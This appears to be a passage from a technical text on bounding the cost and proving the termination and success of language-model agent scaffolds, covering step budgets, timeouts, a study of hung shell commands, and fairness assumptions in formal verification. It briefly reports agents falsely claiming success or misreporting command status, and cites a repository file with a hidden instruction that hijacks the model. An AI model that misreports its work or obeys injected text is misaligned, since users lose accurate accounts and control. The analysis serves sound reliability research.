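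One iteration of an agent loop usually makes a model call and a tool call, so the most a run can cost is the maximum number of iterations times the sum of the maximum costs of the two calls. If a model call costs at most three cents and a tool call one cent, 20 iterations cost at most 80 cents. Multiplying 20 by the price of the most expensive single call gives 60 cents, which is too low because it leaves out the tool calls.

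Even the price of a model call may rise as the log grows. If each step adds 2,000 tokens to the prompt, the twentieth prompt contains 40,000 tokens, and the 20 prompts together contain 420,000. An estimate based on the first prompt would be less than a tenth of that total.

The number of iterations is easy to misjudge when an agent can start copies of itself. The fixₙ loop runs its body at most n times only if each run of the body continues the loop at most once. If the body splits the task in half and calls fixₙ₋₁ on each part, it runs once at the top level, twice at the next, four times at the one after that, and 2ⁿ − 1 times in total. With n = 20, that is 1,048,575 runs. The loop still terminates because n decreases with each nested call, but n limits only the depth of the call tree, not its size. If the model also chooses how many copies to start, without a cap, no single size limit holds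 for all possible trees, even those of depth two.

A single counter shared by all the copies fixes this. Each copy must check and lower the counter in one operation before calling the model. Otherwise, two copies could both read "one call left" and both proceed. Sterling's example of two agents that share a $100,000 purchasing budget has the same problem, and in both cases a central component that approves requests one at a time solves it.

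### The premise that every call returns

None of these counters changes while a call is pending. The proof of the Dafny method simply assumes that each call to `AskModel` returns, because Dafny treats a method as terminating unless its declaration includes the clause `decreases *`. Adding that clause to `AskModel` would fairly describe a network service that can hang, but Dafny would then reject `Repair` unless it had the clause too.

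With a timeout, the scaffold stops waiting for a reply after a set number of seconds and continues with the value "timed out" instead. The clock has to run independently of the call, because a loop that checks the time only at the start of each turn can't interrupt a call that hangs partway through one. With a 60-second timeout on each of 300 requests and a 120-second timeout on each of 20 tool calls, the waiting adds up to at most 20,400 seconds, or five hours and 40 minutes. A scaffold that should finish sooner can set one deadline for the whole run and limit each call to the time left.

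Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *RECEIPT*, use the term "return assumption" for an agent's assumption that every tool call returns within a bounded time with the requested action finished. This combines termination and success for a single command, and they found that scaffolds often achieve one by sacrificing the other.

One study ran shell commands through eight agent scaffolds on Linux, with a scripted server in place of the language model, and recorded how each scaffold handled a command that ran too long.

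| Scaffold | Limit found by Yang and colleagues | What it means for the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | moves the command to the background after 120 s | the call returns, the command continues |
| Codex CLI | the tool call returns after 10 s | the call returns, perhaps before the command has finished |
| OpenCode | sends SIGTERM after 120 s | the program can catch or ignore this signal |
| mini-SWE-agent | sends SIGKILL after 30 s | the program cannot ignore this signal |
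| Gemini CLI | sends SIGTERM after 300 s idle | a command that keeps printing can run on |
| Goose, Aider | none | a stuck command can block the run |
| Terminus 2 | none | the call returns after a delay that the model chooses |

These limits apply to a single command and are independent of how many steps each scaffold allows. Aider, for example, caps the number of times it sends test failures back to the model, but if a test command hangs and nothing ends it, the agent never reaches the next attempt. Bounding a whole run in Terminus 2 requires capping the delay as well as the number of steps.

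### Commands that wait for an answer

When a command does not return, it is often waiting for an answer to a prompt. Many command-line programs require a confirmation or a password before they act. Yang and colleagues collected 158 such invocations of 77 programs and ran them with nobody to answer. They varied only the connection that supplies the program's input, which was closed, an open pipe into which nobody wrote, or a terminal at which nobody typed.

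| Outcome | Closed input | Open pipe | Terminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hung until stopped | 14 | 101 | 123 |
| Ended with an error | 81 | 35 | 0 |
| Reported success without doing the action | 18 | 1 | 0 |
| Acted without the confirmation | 12 | 7 | 0 |
| Finished normally | 31 | 13 | 2 |
| Total | 156 | 157 | 125 |

When no terminal is attached, seven of the eight scaffolds close the command's input, which nearly always makes the command end. But 18 of the 156 commands (11.5%) then returned a success code without having done what the caller asked. With closed input, `docker system prune`, which should delete unused data, deletes nothing and reports no error, and `ssh-keygen` writes a key without a passphrase when it should have asked. A timeout is still necessary, since 14 commands hung even with their input closed.

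Each run in this experiment had an eight-second limit, so "hung" means that a command had not finished by then. The catalog contains only commands that prompt for input, so its percentages don't describe the typical agent session.

Yang and colleagues examined the logs of six developers who used Claude Code and Codex at one company, and found that only 81 of 52,953 shell calls timed out. Two annotators independently agreed that 27 of the 81 were loops the agent had written to wait for a build, a test pipeline or the output of a background task. A step budget could not have ended these loops, because each ran inside a single tool call. The agents also issued 2,910 commands that only checked whether a process was still alive, and each check uses up part of a step budget.

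In public records of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, the share of calls recorded as not returned was higher and varied by interface. It was 6.0% for scaffolds that type into a terminal multiplexer, a program that keeps a terminal session open between calls, and 0.7% for scaffolds that connect to commands through pipes. The records came from different submissions with different models, so the interface may not account for the whole difference. "Not returned" also includes commands that the scaffold deliberately left running.

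### What the scaffold says after a timeout

A timeout ends the wait without establishing what happened to the command. If a scaffold stops waiting for a merge request after 60 seconds, the server may have merged the patch after 59 seconds or may still be about to merge it, so retrying can repeat the action. The scaffold should therefore report a timeout to the caller as "outcome unknown", not as success or failure.

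Scaffolds can let a command end before it finishes its work. In Yang and colleagues' tests on Windows, Codex killed a 100-second command after 10 to 14 seconds, and the agent then told the user that it was still running. When a Claude Code sub-agent launched a 150-second command in the scaffold's background mode, the command died after two to six seconds, when the sub-agent returned, and the agent received no notice.

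The tool that Yang and colleagues propose, also called Receipt, tries to report the command's real state. Ten times a second, it checks the operating system's record of what each thread of the command is waiting for. It diagnoses a wait for input when a thread is trying to read from the command's own input, no other process could supply that input, and this continues for a second with no output and almost no computation. The scaffold then interrupts the command and shows the agent which program requested input, the text of the prompt, and a notice that nobody has verified the command's earlier effects. Receipt reported 102 of 120 commands that wait at a terminal, with a median delay of 1.1 seconds.

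Agents did better with a full report of an interruption than with a brief notice. Yang and colleagues built 25 pairs of tasks in which one version has a required program ask a question and the other does not. For this comparison they ran the question versions of the first 15 pairs three times with each of five open-weight models from 2024, for 225 runs per condition. The detector and the interruption were the same in both conditions, but the agent got either Receipt's full report or a one-line notice that the scaffold had interrupted the command. With the full report, agents completed 174 runs and falsely claimed success in 8, compared with 161 and 20 with the notice. The models are old, so these totals are weak evidence of what a current agent would achieve, but the comparison supports giving agents an informative report when a budget is exhausted or a command is interrupted.

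Receipt does not replace timeouts. Its rule deliberately excludes a program that is waiting for a network server, and a program stuck in a calculation does not look idle. Either could run forever without triggering a report. The experiments still limited each command to 30 seconds.

### What the model checker proved

Interrupting commands in a terminal that stays open also creates a hazard. Terminus 2 may have more keystrokes queued when a command asks for input, and the next keystrokes in the queue then become the answer. In one test, a database migration script asked for confirmation while a command to change directory was queued. Terminus 2 sent that command as the reply, and the script rebuilt the database.

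Yang and colleagues wrote a protocol for the order of keystrokes, interruptions and reports, and checked it with TLC, a program that explores every reachable state of a specification written in Lamport's language TLA+. The model contains a sender that types, an observer that may interrupt, the agent, and a program that may exit between any two steps. Seven properties forbid particular orders of events. For example, a queued keystroke must not answer a question that the agent has not seen, and a stale keystroke must not reach the shell after an interruption. Without the protocol's rules, five of the seven properties fail. With five of the rules in place, TLC found no violation in 499 states, and a separate, smaller model covered the remaining two rules.

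All seven are safety properties, which TLC checked as invariants. A protocol that never delivered any keystroke would satisfy them. A separate check of EF claims rules out such a protocol by showing that a reply to a live program, an interruption and a new command after a report all remain reachable. The model does not address whether a command ever ends, so the bounded time in the return assumption still depends on a timeout. The model also simplifies the code's behavior by treating the final check on a program and the signal to stop it as one step.

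### The price of stopping

A budget turns an endless run into a reported failure. It caps the bill and lets the system tell the user within a known time that the agent has given up. An adversarial model can still make the agent exhaust the budget every time. The right size for the budget depends on how likely each attempt is to succeed, which cannot be derived from the assumption that the model may behave arbitrarily.

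Any limit can also cut off work that would have succeeded. A budget of ten attempts loses a patch that would have come on the eleventh. In some of the 81 production timeouts, the build that the agent was waiting for may have been progressing normally. Short limits on silence are particularly crude. Yang and colleagues tested a watchdog that ends a command after one second without output, and it stopped 82 of 119 commands that were not waiting for input, including long computations and network waits. A longer limit would stop fewer of these commands, but the agent would wait longer for commands that are stuck. No fixed limit avoids both errors, because silence alone doesn't show whether a program will finish.

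Within its step budget, the model can take any action the scaffold permits. Limiting an agent to 20 steps does not make any single step safe, since one step is enough to delete a directory if the scaffold allows it. The invariants that protect the workspace and the merge rule have to hold at every step, including the last, when the scaffold is cleaning up after a timeout and might accept whatever the model has produced.

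## Fairness assumptions that rule out endless failure

Without a budget, the repair agent can miss a merge only by failing forever. A fairness assumption rules out such runs by stating that if a useful output is possible infinitely often, the model eventually produces it. This is one kind of progress assumption, which is an assumption about the model that we add to prove success.

Computer scientists developed fairness for concurrent programs, in which a scheduler decides which process runs next and might neglect one forever. Francez (1986), in *Fair Termination of Concurrent Processes*, observes that researchers nevertheless stated almost all the then-recent results for nondeterministic programs, which at some points have several possible next steps. An agent loop is such a program, since the model's reply determines the next step.

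### Weak and strong fairness

For a step t, such as the one from *asking* to *testing a good patch*, let *can(t)* be true in the states where t could come next, and *does(t)* be true in the states where the run takes t next.

- Weak fairness for t is FG *can(t)* → GF *does(t)*. If t is always possible from some point on, the run takes it infinitely often.
- Strong fairness for t is GF *can(t)* → GF *does(t)*. If t is possible infinitely often, the run takes it infinitely often.

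In *Impartiality, Justice and Fairness*, Lehmann, Pnueli and Stavi defined weak fairness, which they called "justice", and strong fairness, which they called "fairness". A step that is always possible is also possible infinitely often, so every strongly fair run is weakly fair. Strong fairness is a stronger assumption that excludes more runs, so more properties can be proved under it.

Weak fairness does not rule out endless failure by the repair agent. Suppose the model returns only malformed text, so the run alternates between *asking* and *malformed*. A good patch could come next in *asking*, but the only possible step in *malformed* is the scaffold's return to *asking*. A good patch therefore never stays possible, so the condition FG *can(t)* is false and the run counts as weakly fair. The same happens if the model sends only bad patches, because no patch can arrive while the tests run.

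Lehmann and colleagues defined strong fairness because of a similar case. Two processes share a semaphore, a variable that admits one process at a time to a critical section. One process enters and leaves repeatedly. The other can enter only when the section is free, so its entry is possible infinitely often but never continuously, and it can wait forever in a weakly fair run. Strong fairness excludes that run and, for the same reason, the repair agent's endless run of malformed replies.

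Whether weak fairness is enough also depends on how finely we divide the run into steps. If a single step covered the call, the parsing, the tests and the return to *asking*, a good patch would be possible in every state before the merge, and weak fairness would be enough. Strong fairness is enough with either division.

Tools for checking agents may supply only weak fairness, and apply it to whole processes. *TraceFix* (2026) describes protocols for teams of agents in PlusCal, a language that translates into TLA+, and represents each decision by a language model as a free choice, for example between approving work and requesting revisions. It declares every agent a "fair process", but this does not affect the results because *TraceFix* checks only safety properties. The declaration would not be enough to prove success either, because weak fairness to a process excludes only runs in which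 the process could always act and never does, and an agent that requests revisions forever keeps acting. Van Glabbeek and Höfner (2018) show in *Progress, Justness and Fairness* that strong fairness to processes has the same gap. Their example is a single process that can either repeat one action or finish with another, and it may repeat the first forever. Proving success requires a fairness assumption about the model's choices.

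An assumption slightly weaker than strong fairness would be enough for the repair agent. Van Glabbeek and Höfner propose "strong weak fairness", under which a response must come if a request for it stands continuously and the response is possible infinitely often. Their motivating example is a clerk who serves three windows in turn, which seems fair but violates strong fairness if a customer at the third window always goes home before the clerk gets there. Strong weak fairness is sufficient for the repair agent because the bug report stays open for the whole run. It would not be if the user kept withdrawing and refiling the report.

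### Proving success with a response rule

A response property has the form G(p → F q), which means that whenever p holds, q holds then or later. Success is a response property in which p describes the start of the run and q the merge. Bargmann and Wehrheim (2026), in *Towards Proving Liveness on Weak Memory*, restate a rule by Manna and Pnueli for proving such properties under weak fairness. To use it, one sorts the states into groups, gives each state a rank, and names one "helpful" step for each group short of q. The rule has four premises:

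1. Whenever p holds, the system is in one of the groups.
2. Every step either lowers the rank or stays in the same group at the same rank.
3. The helpful step always lowers the rank.
4. The helpful step is possible in every state of its group.

The repair agent needs four ranks.

| States | Rank | Helpful step |
|---|---|---|
| asking, malformed, testing a bad patch | 3 | the model returns a good patch |
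| testing a good patch | 2 | the tests pass |
| passed | 1 | the scaffold merges the patch |
| merged | 0 | none needed |

The run starts in *asking*, so premise 1 holds. A malformed reply or a bad patch leads to another state of rank 3, and from there the scaffold returns to *asking*. Every other step before the merge lowers the rank, so premises 2 and 3 hold as well. Premise 4 fails, since a good patch can't arrive in *malformed* or in *testing a bad patch*. Strong fairness allows a weaker version of it:

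- From every state of the group, the run eventually either leaves the group or reaches a state in which the helpful step is possible.

This holds, because *malformed* and *testing a bad patch* each have one possible next step, and it leads to *asking*.

Suppose that a strongly fair run never merges. Its rank never rises and cannot fall forever, so from some point on it stays the same. If it stays at 3, the run returns to *asking* infinitely often. A good patch is possible each time, so by strong fairness one arrives and the rank falls to 2, which is a contradiction. The rank cannot stay at 2 or 1 either, because the helpful step is the only possible one in those states. So every strongly fair run merges. The merged patch must have passed the tests, by the merge rule, which we proved without any assumption about the model.

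Lehmann and colleagues establish the weaker premise with a procedure they call Method F. They build a smaller program that stops in any state where the helpful step is possible, and prove that this program terminates. Here, the smaller program takes one step, from *malformed* or *testing a bad patch* to *asking*, and stops. Larger cases may require applying the method again to the smaller program, but each application removes one process, so the procedure eventually ends.

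The proof assumes strong fairness only for the good reply. For the scaffold's own steps, it assumes only that a scaffold that can take a step eventually does. Van Glabbeek and Höfner call this "progress" and note that ordinary implementations almost always satisfy it. TLA+ lets users attach fairness to individual actions, so a specification can assume strong fairness for the good reply alone. According to *TLA-Verus* (2026), the interactive prover for TLA+ has only limited support for liveness proofs. The alternative is to check every state with TLC.

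### Two good replies in a row

The repair agent needed only one good reply to finish its task, so it did not matter much how we described the step that had to be fair. The description matters when a task needs two good replies in a row. Suppose the scaffold asks for a patch and then, in the next call, for a new test that would have caught the bug. If the new test is bad, the scaffold discards the patch too and starts again.

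| State | After a good reply | After a bad reply |
|---|---|---|
| asking for a patch | asking for a test | asking for a patch |
| asking for a test | done | asking for a patch |

Suppose a model alternates between good and bad replies, writing a good patch, then a bad test, then a good patch, and so on forever. This run satisfies strong fairness to outputs, because good and bad replies are both always possible and each kind comes every second call, but the agent never finishes.

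Under strong fairness to transitions, meaning to each arrow between two particular states, the run is unfair because the arrow from *asking for a test* to *done* is possible every second call and the run never takes it. Excluding such runs is enough to prove success. Every reply in *asking for a test* either finishes the task or leads back to *asking for a patch*, so a run that never finishes must be in *asking for a patch* infinitely often. By fairness, the run then reaches *asking for a test* infinitely often, and by fairness again it reaches *done*.

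Van Glabbeek and Höfner prove that in a system with finitely many states, under strong fairness to every transition, every run reaches a goal exactly when the goal remains reachable from every state the system can get into (AG EF *goal*). Suppose the goal is always reachable but some fair run misses it. The run visits some state infinitely often. Let n be the number of steps in the shortest route from that state to the goal. The first step is possible infinitely often, so the run takes it infinitely often, and therefore also visits infinitely often a state that is n − 1 steps from the goal. Repeating the argument brings the run to the goal, which contradicts the assumption. Conversely, if some reachable state has no route to the goal, a run that gets there cannot go on to reach the goal under any sensible fairness assumption.

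For a scaffold with a finite diagram, a program can decide whether success is guaranteed under strong fairness to transitions. The check finds dead ends but doesn't measure how long success would take. A scaffold that required a thousand good replies in a row, and started again after every bad one, would pass, because the thousandth good reply always remains reachable. Strong fairness to transitions proves exactly the liveness properties that hold with probability 1 no matter what positive probabilities the transitions have, even tiny ones.

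### When the transcript is part of the state

The general result depends on some state recurring, but a real agent's state includes its log, which grows with every failed attempt. *Asking* with six failures in the log and *asking* with seven are therefore different states, and the run visits each at most once. Strong fairness to transitions applies only to transitions that are possible infinitely often. Each transition from one of these states to a good patch is possible at most once, so an endless run of malformed replies satisfies the assumption.

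Including the log makes the proof fail, even though the log has no effect on what the scaffold can do next. Van Glabbeek and Höfner show the same problem with a program in which one thread increments a number while another waits to set it to zero. Fairness to transitions guarantees that the number eventually becomes zero if the program's diagram has two states, *positive* and *zero*, but not if it has a separate state for each value. For infinite systems, their theorem also requires every infinite run that misses the goal to revisit some state.

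The remedy is to state fairness for classes of states. For the repair agent, all the *asking* states form one class, whatever their logs contain. The assumption is then that if the run is in this class infinitely often, a good patch comes next infinitely often. The proof with ranks still works without changes because it does not depend on the log.

The classes have to suit the task. If all the two-reply agent's calls were in one class, the alternating model would be fair again, and if each log had its own class, every model would be fair. Two calls should share a class unless they differ in something that affects the remaining work, such as which of the two replies the scaffold is waiting for.

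When a scaffold shortens its log to fit the model's limit, states recur in principle, because only finitely many prompts fit within that limit. But there are so many possible prompts that an agent could run for longer than anybody will wait without repeating one, so the fairness assumption still has to be about classes of states.

Restated this way, the assumption is also stronger than it looks, because it requires that a good patch still come whether the agent's prompt contains ten failure messages or ten thousand. In the formal model, a good patch is "possible" after any log because the output type includes it. A real model might not be able to write one after reading ten thousand failure messages.

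### What the proof gives up

Under strong fairness the task eventually succeeds, but there is no limit on the number of steps it can take. For every N, a run with N malformed replies followed by a good patch is fair, so no fixed number of steps is enough for all fair runs. The earlier proof that a finitely branching system which always stops has a fixed bound does not apply here, because the tree of runs still contains the infinite branch of failures. Fairness rules out that branch, but every finite prefix of it is also the start of a fair run.

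An ordinary ranking function cannot prove termination that depends on fairness. Apt, Pnueli and Stavi (1984) illustrate this with a loop that on each turn either does nothing or sets a flag that ends the loop. Every fair run ends, but a turn that does nothing leaves the state unchanged, so it cannot lower any rank.

Apt and Olderog (1983), in *Proof Rules and Transformations Dealing with Fairness*, get around the difficulty by changing the program. The new version assigns arbitrary numbers to extra variables and has only fair runs. Applied to the repair agent, the idea looks like this in Dafny:

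```
method RepairIfFair() returns (r: Result)
  ensures r == Merged
{
  var log: seq<string> := [];
  ghost var z: nat := *;
  while true
    decreases z
  {
    var o := AskModel(log);
    if o == GoodPatch { return Merged; }
    assume {:axiom} z > 0;
    z := z - 1;
    log := log + ["attempt failed"];
  }
}
```

The variable `z` is an upper limit on the failures still to come. It is a "ghost" variable, which Dafny uses for verification and removes when it compiles the program. The `assume` line makes the verifier ignore any run in which the model fails after `z` has reached zero. Since `z` falls on every failed turn, the loop terminates, and Dafny accepts `ensures r == Merged`, which it rejected for the version with a budget. Because `z` can start at any number, the length of a run still has no limit, as when the model chose the length of its own plan. The `assume` line contains the entire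 progress assumption, so readers of the code can find it easily.

No finite log can refute the assumption, either. After a million failed attempts, the next reply could still be a good patch, which would make the run fair. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra objected to fairness on these grounds. Schneider and Lamport (1988), in *Another Position Paper on Fairness*, replied that the same argument would make termination a meaningless requirement, since watching a program for a finite time cannot refute termination either. A later comment on the paper gives the real argument for fairness as its usefulness in reasoning about concurrent systems.

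That is a good defense of the concept, but it does not justify assuming that a language model is fair. Van Glabbeek and Höfner separate two uses of fairness. In a specification, fairness is a requirement that the system's builder must meet, and the programmer of a scheduler can meet it with a queue, for example. When someone verifies an existing system, fairness is a hypothesis, and if it is false, the liveness proof guarantees nothing. The author of a scaffold can usually only hypothesize that the model is fair, because somebody else trained it and nobody built it to be fair to good patches.

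The assumption can be false for reasons other than bad luck. Suppose the bug report concerns a security hole and the model refuses to discuss how attackers could use it. Asking again will probably produce another refusal. Or suppose a file in the repository contains a hidden instruction to answer every request with a poem. Once the file's text is in the log, each new prompt repeats the instruction. A model that obeys it returns malformed text every time, which violates the assumption.

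Van Glabbeek and Höfner give an example in which Bob keeps calling Alice, who can always either answer the phone or do something else. Under each of the many notions of fairness they compare, Bob eventually gets through, but Alice may not want to talk to him. They write that "nothing in our understanding of the physical universe" supports the belief that trying often enough brings success, and conclude that fairness assumptions are unwarranted by default. They make an exception for cases such as a protocol that resends messages over an unreliable channel. Without assuming that some messages get through, one could not prove any such protocol correct, and so could not check its logic for other mistakes.

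Some failures of a language-model agent resemble those of the unreliable channel. If the model's provider is overloaded, or a reply occasionally lacks a closing bracket, it is reasonable to retry and to assume fairness as an idealization. Refusals, injected instructions and bugs too hard for the model to fix are more like Alice. A scaffold cannot always tell which kind of failure it faces, so fairness alone is a poor basis for promising users that a task will be completed.

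If the fairness assumption is false, the merge rule still holds, because its proof did not use fairness. But the loop may run forever, since it has no budget. Restoring the budget guarantees termination, but strong fairness then no longer proves success. Suppose the scaffold stops after ten calls and all ten fail. No good patch is possible after that, so the run satisfies strong fairness even though it ends without a merge. The proof of success therefore applies only to the loop without a budget, which few people would want to deploy.

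Assuming fairness is still a useful way to test the design. A scaffold that switches permanently to read-only mode after three malformed replies fails the test even under strong fairness, and running it longer would not help.

### Assumptions that forbid finite runs

A fairness assumption should exclude only infinite runs. Lamport calls an assumption machine closed for a system if every finite run of the system can be continued in a way that satisfies the assumption. *Appraising Fairness in Languages for Distributed Programming*, by Apt, Francez and Katz, calls the same requirement feasibility and explains it in terms of schedulers. A scheduler cannot predict how a program will continue, so it must never be able to reach a point from which no fair continuation exists. Strong fairness meets the requirement for the repair agent, because a good patch could still come next after any number of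 failures.

Now suppose an agent stops after ten calls, and we assume that the model eventually returns a good patch. After ten failures the scaffold makes no more calls, so no good patch can follow. The assumption therefore excludes a finite run that the system can produce, even though it mentions no number. Suppose the scaffold also merges the latest patch when its calls run out, whether or not the patch passed the tests. This fault appears only in runs with ten failures, all of which the assumption excludes. We could then "prove" that the scaffold merges only patches that pass the tests, even though ten bad patches in a row would make it merge one that failed.

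A machine-closed fairness assumption cannot make a system satisfy a safety property that it would otherwise violate. If some run violates a safety property, a finite prefix of that run already does. Machine closure means that this prefix can be extended to a run that satisfies the assumption, and the extended run contains the same violation. Apt and colleagues rely on this when they note that fairness assumptions do not affect safety properties.

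An assumption can easily fail the requirement. Lehmann and colleagues first considered "impartiality", under which every process takes infinitely many steps in an infinite run. In their example program, one process takes a single step and stops while another may loop forever. None of the program's infinite runs is impartial, so under this assumption it counts as terminating, which they reject as unreasonable. Justice avoids the problem because it applies only to steps that remain possible. Apt and colleagues give another example, the rule that all choices possible infinitely often must occur equally often. Their program adds one to a number on every turn using one of two choices, one always available and the other available only when the number is divisible by three. The restricted choice can occur on at most one turn in three, so the two can never occur equally often.

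Fairness to classes can also fail if there are too many classes. Consider an agent that answers requests forever, has two possible replies to each, and keeps a complete log. For any infinite run, take the class of all transitions that the run does not use. A transition in this class is always possible, but the run never takes one, so the run is unfair to the class. If every set of transitions counted as a class, no run would be fair. Van Glabbeek and Höfner prove that this cannot happen if at most countably many classes are possible in each state, so a finite list of named classes is always safe.

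A scaffold's own behavior can also make an assumption about its environment false. A robot controller in *Realizability Is Not Enough* (2026) does this when it stops trying after a failure.

### Bounded fairness

A fairness assumption is machine-closed if every finite run has a continuation that satisfies it. No finite log can then show that the assumption was violated, so an assumption whose violations can be detected from a log must forbid some finite runs and cannot be machine-closed.

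The simplest such assumption sets a fixed bound on the delay. Alur and Henzinger, in *Finitary Fairness*, call a run strongly k-bounded if it takes a step at least once in every k consecutive times that step is possible. For the repair agent, this means at most k − 1 failed attempts in a row. For any fixed k, the assumption is a safety property, so if k is 10, a log with ten consecutive failures refutes it.

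The assumption also restores the limit on the number of steps. Each failed attempt takes two steps in the six-state diagram, and the successful one takes three, so the agent merges within 2(k − 1) + 3 = 2k + 1 steps, or 21 steps if k is 10. With a step budget of at least k calls, the scaffold stops with any model, and it stops with a merge if the assumption holds. If it returns `Exhausted`, the log shows that the assumption was false for this task.

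For a loop with one kind of success, assuming a good patch within ten calls is close to assuming that the loop finishes. The assumption is more useful when a task has several stages. Suppose the two-reply agent needs at most five tries to get a good patch each time it asks for one, and at most five tries in total to get a good test. It then asks for a test at most five times, with at most five patch calls before each, so it finishes within 5 × 5 + 5 = 30 calls. As before, the bounds must apply to the transitions, because a bound on outputs is not enough. The alternating model returns a good reply within any two calls, which is a very tight bound on outputs, but the agent still never finishes.

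A fixed bound on consecutive failures rules out some finite runs, so it has the same danger as the faulty scaffold above. If we assume that ten consecutive failures never happen, a verifier will accept any code that runs only after the tenth consecutive failure. Safety proofs must therefore not rely on the bound.

Alur and Henzinger study finitary fairness, which requires only that some bound k exists for each run and leaves its value unknown. They justify this with an argument about schedulers that have finitely many states and make no random choices. If a scheduler with k states could postpone a step k + 1 times in a row, it would return to an earlier state while postponing and could repeat the same cycle forever, which a fair scheduler must not do. Every fair scheduler of this kind is therefore bounded. Finitary fairness is still stronger than strong fairness. If a model that works through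 an endless series of bugs fails once before its first good patch, twice before its second, and so on, it is strongly fair, but no single k bounds the number of failures before every good patch.

With k unknown, no finite log can refute the assumption, and there is again no limit known in advance. Anyone who wants an assumption that a monitor can check therefore has to choose a specific k. Leaving k unknown still makes proofs easier, because one can add a variable with an unspecified initial value to stand for k, much like `z` in the Dafny method, and then use an ordinary ranking function that falls at every step. Alur and Henzinger show that, for finite-state programs, exactly the same temporal-logic properties hold under finitary fairness as under the fairness assumption it is based on. *Promptness and Bounded Fairness in Concurrent and Parameterized Systems* (2019) shows that model checking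 under bounded fairness is decidable for finite systems.

Any particular limit on waiting time is somewhat arbitrary. *Concurrent games and semi-random determinacy* (2018) objects that it would be strange to gladly accept a wait of b time units but refuse a wait of b + 1. It instead proposes limiting the number of unsolved problems at any time. For an agent that handles a stream of bug reports, this would mean limiting the backlog without setting a fixed deadline for each report.

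Random sampling is another difficulty. Alur and Henzinger note that a scheduler which tosses a fair coin at every step is fair with probability 1 but bounded with probability 0, because an endless series of tosses contains streaks of every length. An agent that samples its replies and works through bug reports for long enough will probably exceed any fixed bound, even if nothing is wrong with the model. Some ordinary runs will therefore reach the `Exhausted` branch, so it needs the same care as the rest of the scaffold.

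## When the scaffold can make its own assumption false

The fairness proof for the repair agent shows that if the model is fair, the agent merges a passing patch. Verification researchers call a statement of this form an assume-guarantee specification. In such a specification, the system must meet a guarantee M if its environment, here mostly the language model, keeps an assumption E. An implication is true whenever its "if" part is false, so a scaffold can satisfy "E implies M" either by meeting M or by making E false.

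A scaffold can make the assumption E false whenever E depends on something the scaffold does. For example, an agent that runs out of calls can no longer receive a good patch. In an extreme case, a scaffold calls the model once, merges the patch if it passes the tests, and otherwise waits forever without calling again. Suppose E is the assumption that a good patch eventually follows every call to the model. If the one reply is malformed, no good patch ever follows, so E is false for that run and the implication "if E holds, the agent merges a passing patch" is true. We can therefore prove this implication for a scaffold that gives up after one failure.

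*Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)* (2016) describes a controller that made one of its own assumptions false. The engineers assumed that the station sensor does not change while the forklift stands still, and that a forklift driving forward eventually leaves the station. The controller sometimes drove forward, stopped while still on the station and never moved again. Because the sensor could not change while the forklift stood still, the forklift could not leave the station as the engineers had assumed, and the controller no longer had to reach its goal.

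### Reactive synthesis and GR(1)

The forklift's controller came from reactive synthesis, in which a program takes a specification and either constructs a controller that satisfies it or reports that none exists. The synthesizer solves a game between the controller and the environment, much like the game on the repair agent's six states. A specification is realizable if the controller has a strategy that meets the guarantees against every environment behavior that satisfies the assumptions. A strategy that wins by making an assumption false is as good as any other in this game, so synthesizers find such strategies easily.

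Synthesis from arbitrary temporal-logic formulas takes time doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Many tools therefore accept only a fragment called GR(1), short for Generalized Reactivity (1), for which the cost is singly exponential. A GR(1) specification has the form

(A_init ∧ A_safe ∧ A_live) → (G_init ∧ G_safe ∧ G_live)

with assumptions A about the environment and guarantees G for the controller. Each side has a condition on the initial state, rules that every step must obey, and liveness conditions of the form GF ψ.

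Tools usually implement the strict reading of the arrow, which requires the controller to obey its safety rules at each step for as long as the environment has obeyed its own. If a liveness assumption fails, the controller no longer has to reach its goals, but it must still follow those rules. The repair agent would still have to follow the merge rule but would no longer have to succeed.

### When the controller stops asking

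*Realizability Is Not Enough*, published by Conner and colleagues in September 2026, shows how a reasonable assumption about retries can create this loophole. The uncertain component in the paper is a robot capability, such as planning a motion or grasping an object, rather than a language model. A synthesized supervisor activates one capability at a time, and the capability reports completion or failure in the next step. Activating a capability corresponds to calling the model, and completion corresponds to a good patch.

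Let a mean that the supervisor activates the capability, let c mean that the capability reports completion, and write X for "in the next state". Conner and colleagues wanted to assume that repeated attempts eventually succeed, and one natural formula is

GF(a → X c).

This formula is true when, infinitely often, either there is no attempt or the attempt succeeds. A supervisor can therefore satisfy it by no longer asking. A supervisor that logs each failure before retrying also satisfies it, even if every attempt fails, because the capability is inactive during each logging step. The formula is equivalent to FG a → GF X c, which is weak fairness, and it is too weak here for the same reason it was too weak for the repair agent.

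Strong fairness, GF a → GF c, would exclude the endless failures, but it does not have the form GF ψ that GR(1) requires. Conner and colleagues instead added pending memory, a variable p that becomes true when the supervisor activates the capability. It stays true through failures and any steps in between, and becomes false on completion unless the supervisor activates the capability again at once. The assumption becomes

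GF(p → X c).

Logging steps no longer satisfy the formula, because p is still true during them. The formula effectively requires that a completion eventually follow every attempt, which is the assumption in the example of the scaffold that gives up. If the supervisor tries once, fails and never tries again, p stays true forever and c can never become true, because a capability reports only when the supervisor activates it. The environment can then no longer satisfy the assumption, so the supervisor doesn't have to meet its goal.

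Applied to the repair agent, the three assumptions differ as follows.

| Assumption about the model | The scaffold retries forever and every reply is malformed | The scaffold stops after one malformed reply |
|---|---|---|
| Weak fairness: GF(*asked* → X *good*) | true | true |
| Strong fairness: GF *asked* → GF *good* | false | true |
| Pending memory: GF(*pending* → X *good*) | false | false |

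An assumption useful for proving success should be false in the middle column, to exclude endless failure. It should be true in the last column, so that a scaffold that stops asking is still required to merge a patch and therefore fails its specification. Only strong fairness meets both conditions. Under the pending version, a verifier would accept the success claim for a scaffold with a budget of ten calls, or even one.

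### Six comparisons of robot supervisors

Conner and colleagues call the formulas above "Fair-Outcome" liveness. They compared them with "System-Goal" liveness, which makes no assumption about the capabilities and weakens the supervisor's own promise instead. With g for the goal, the promise is

GF(g ∨ ¬(a → X c)),

with one such failure term for each capability that can fail. The supervisor must reach its goal infinitely often or observe failed attempts infinitely often. (A supervisor that finishes its task stays in the finished state, so reaching the goal once is enough.)

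They tested each formulation with and without pending memory, and with two encodings. The one-hot encoding has a separate true-or-false variable for each capability, while the enumerated encoding has a single number that names the active one. There were four domains:

- a coffee maker, with a basic set of capabilities and an extended set that can fail;
- a puzzle in which a farmer takes a wolf, a goat and some corn across two rivers;
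- a simulated robot that fetches food from a kitchen, with and without containers it must first open;
- a quadcopter that flies through gates.

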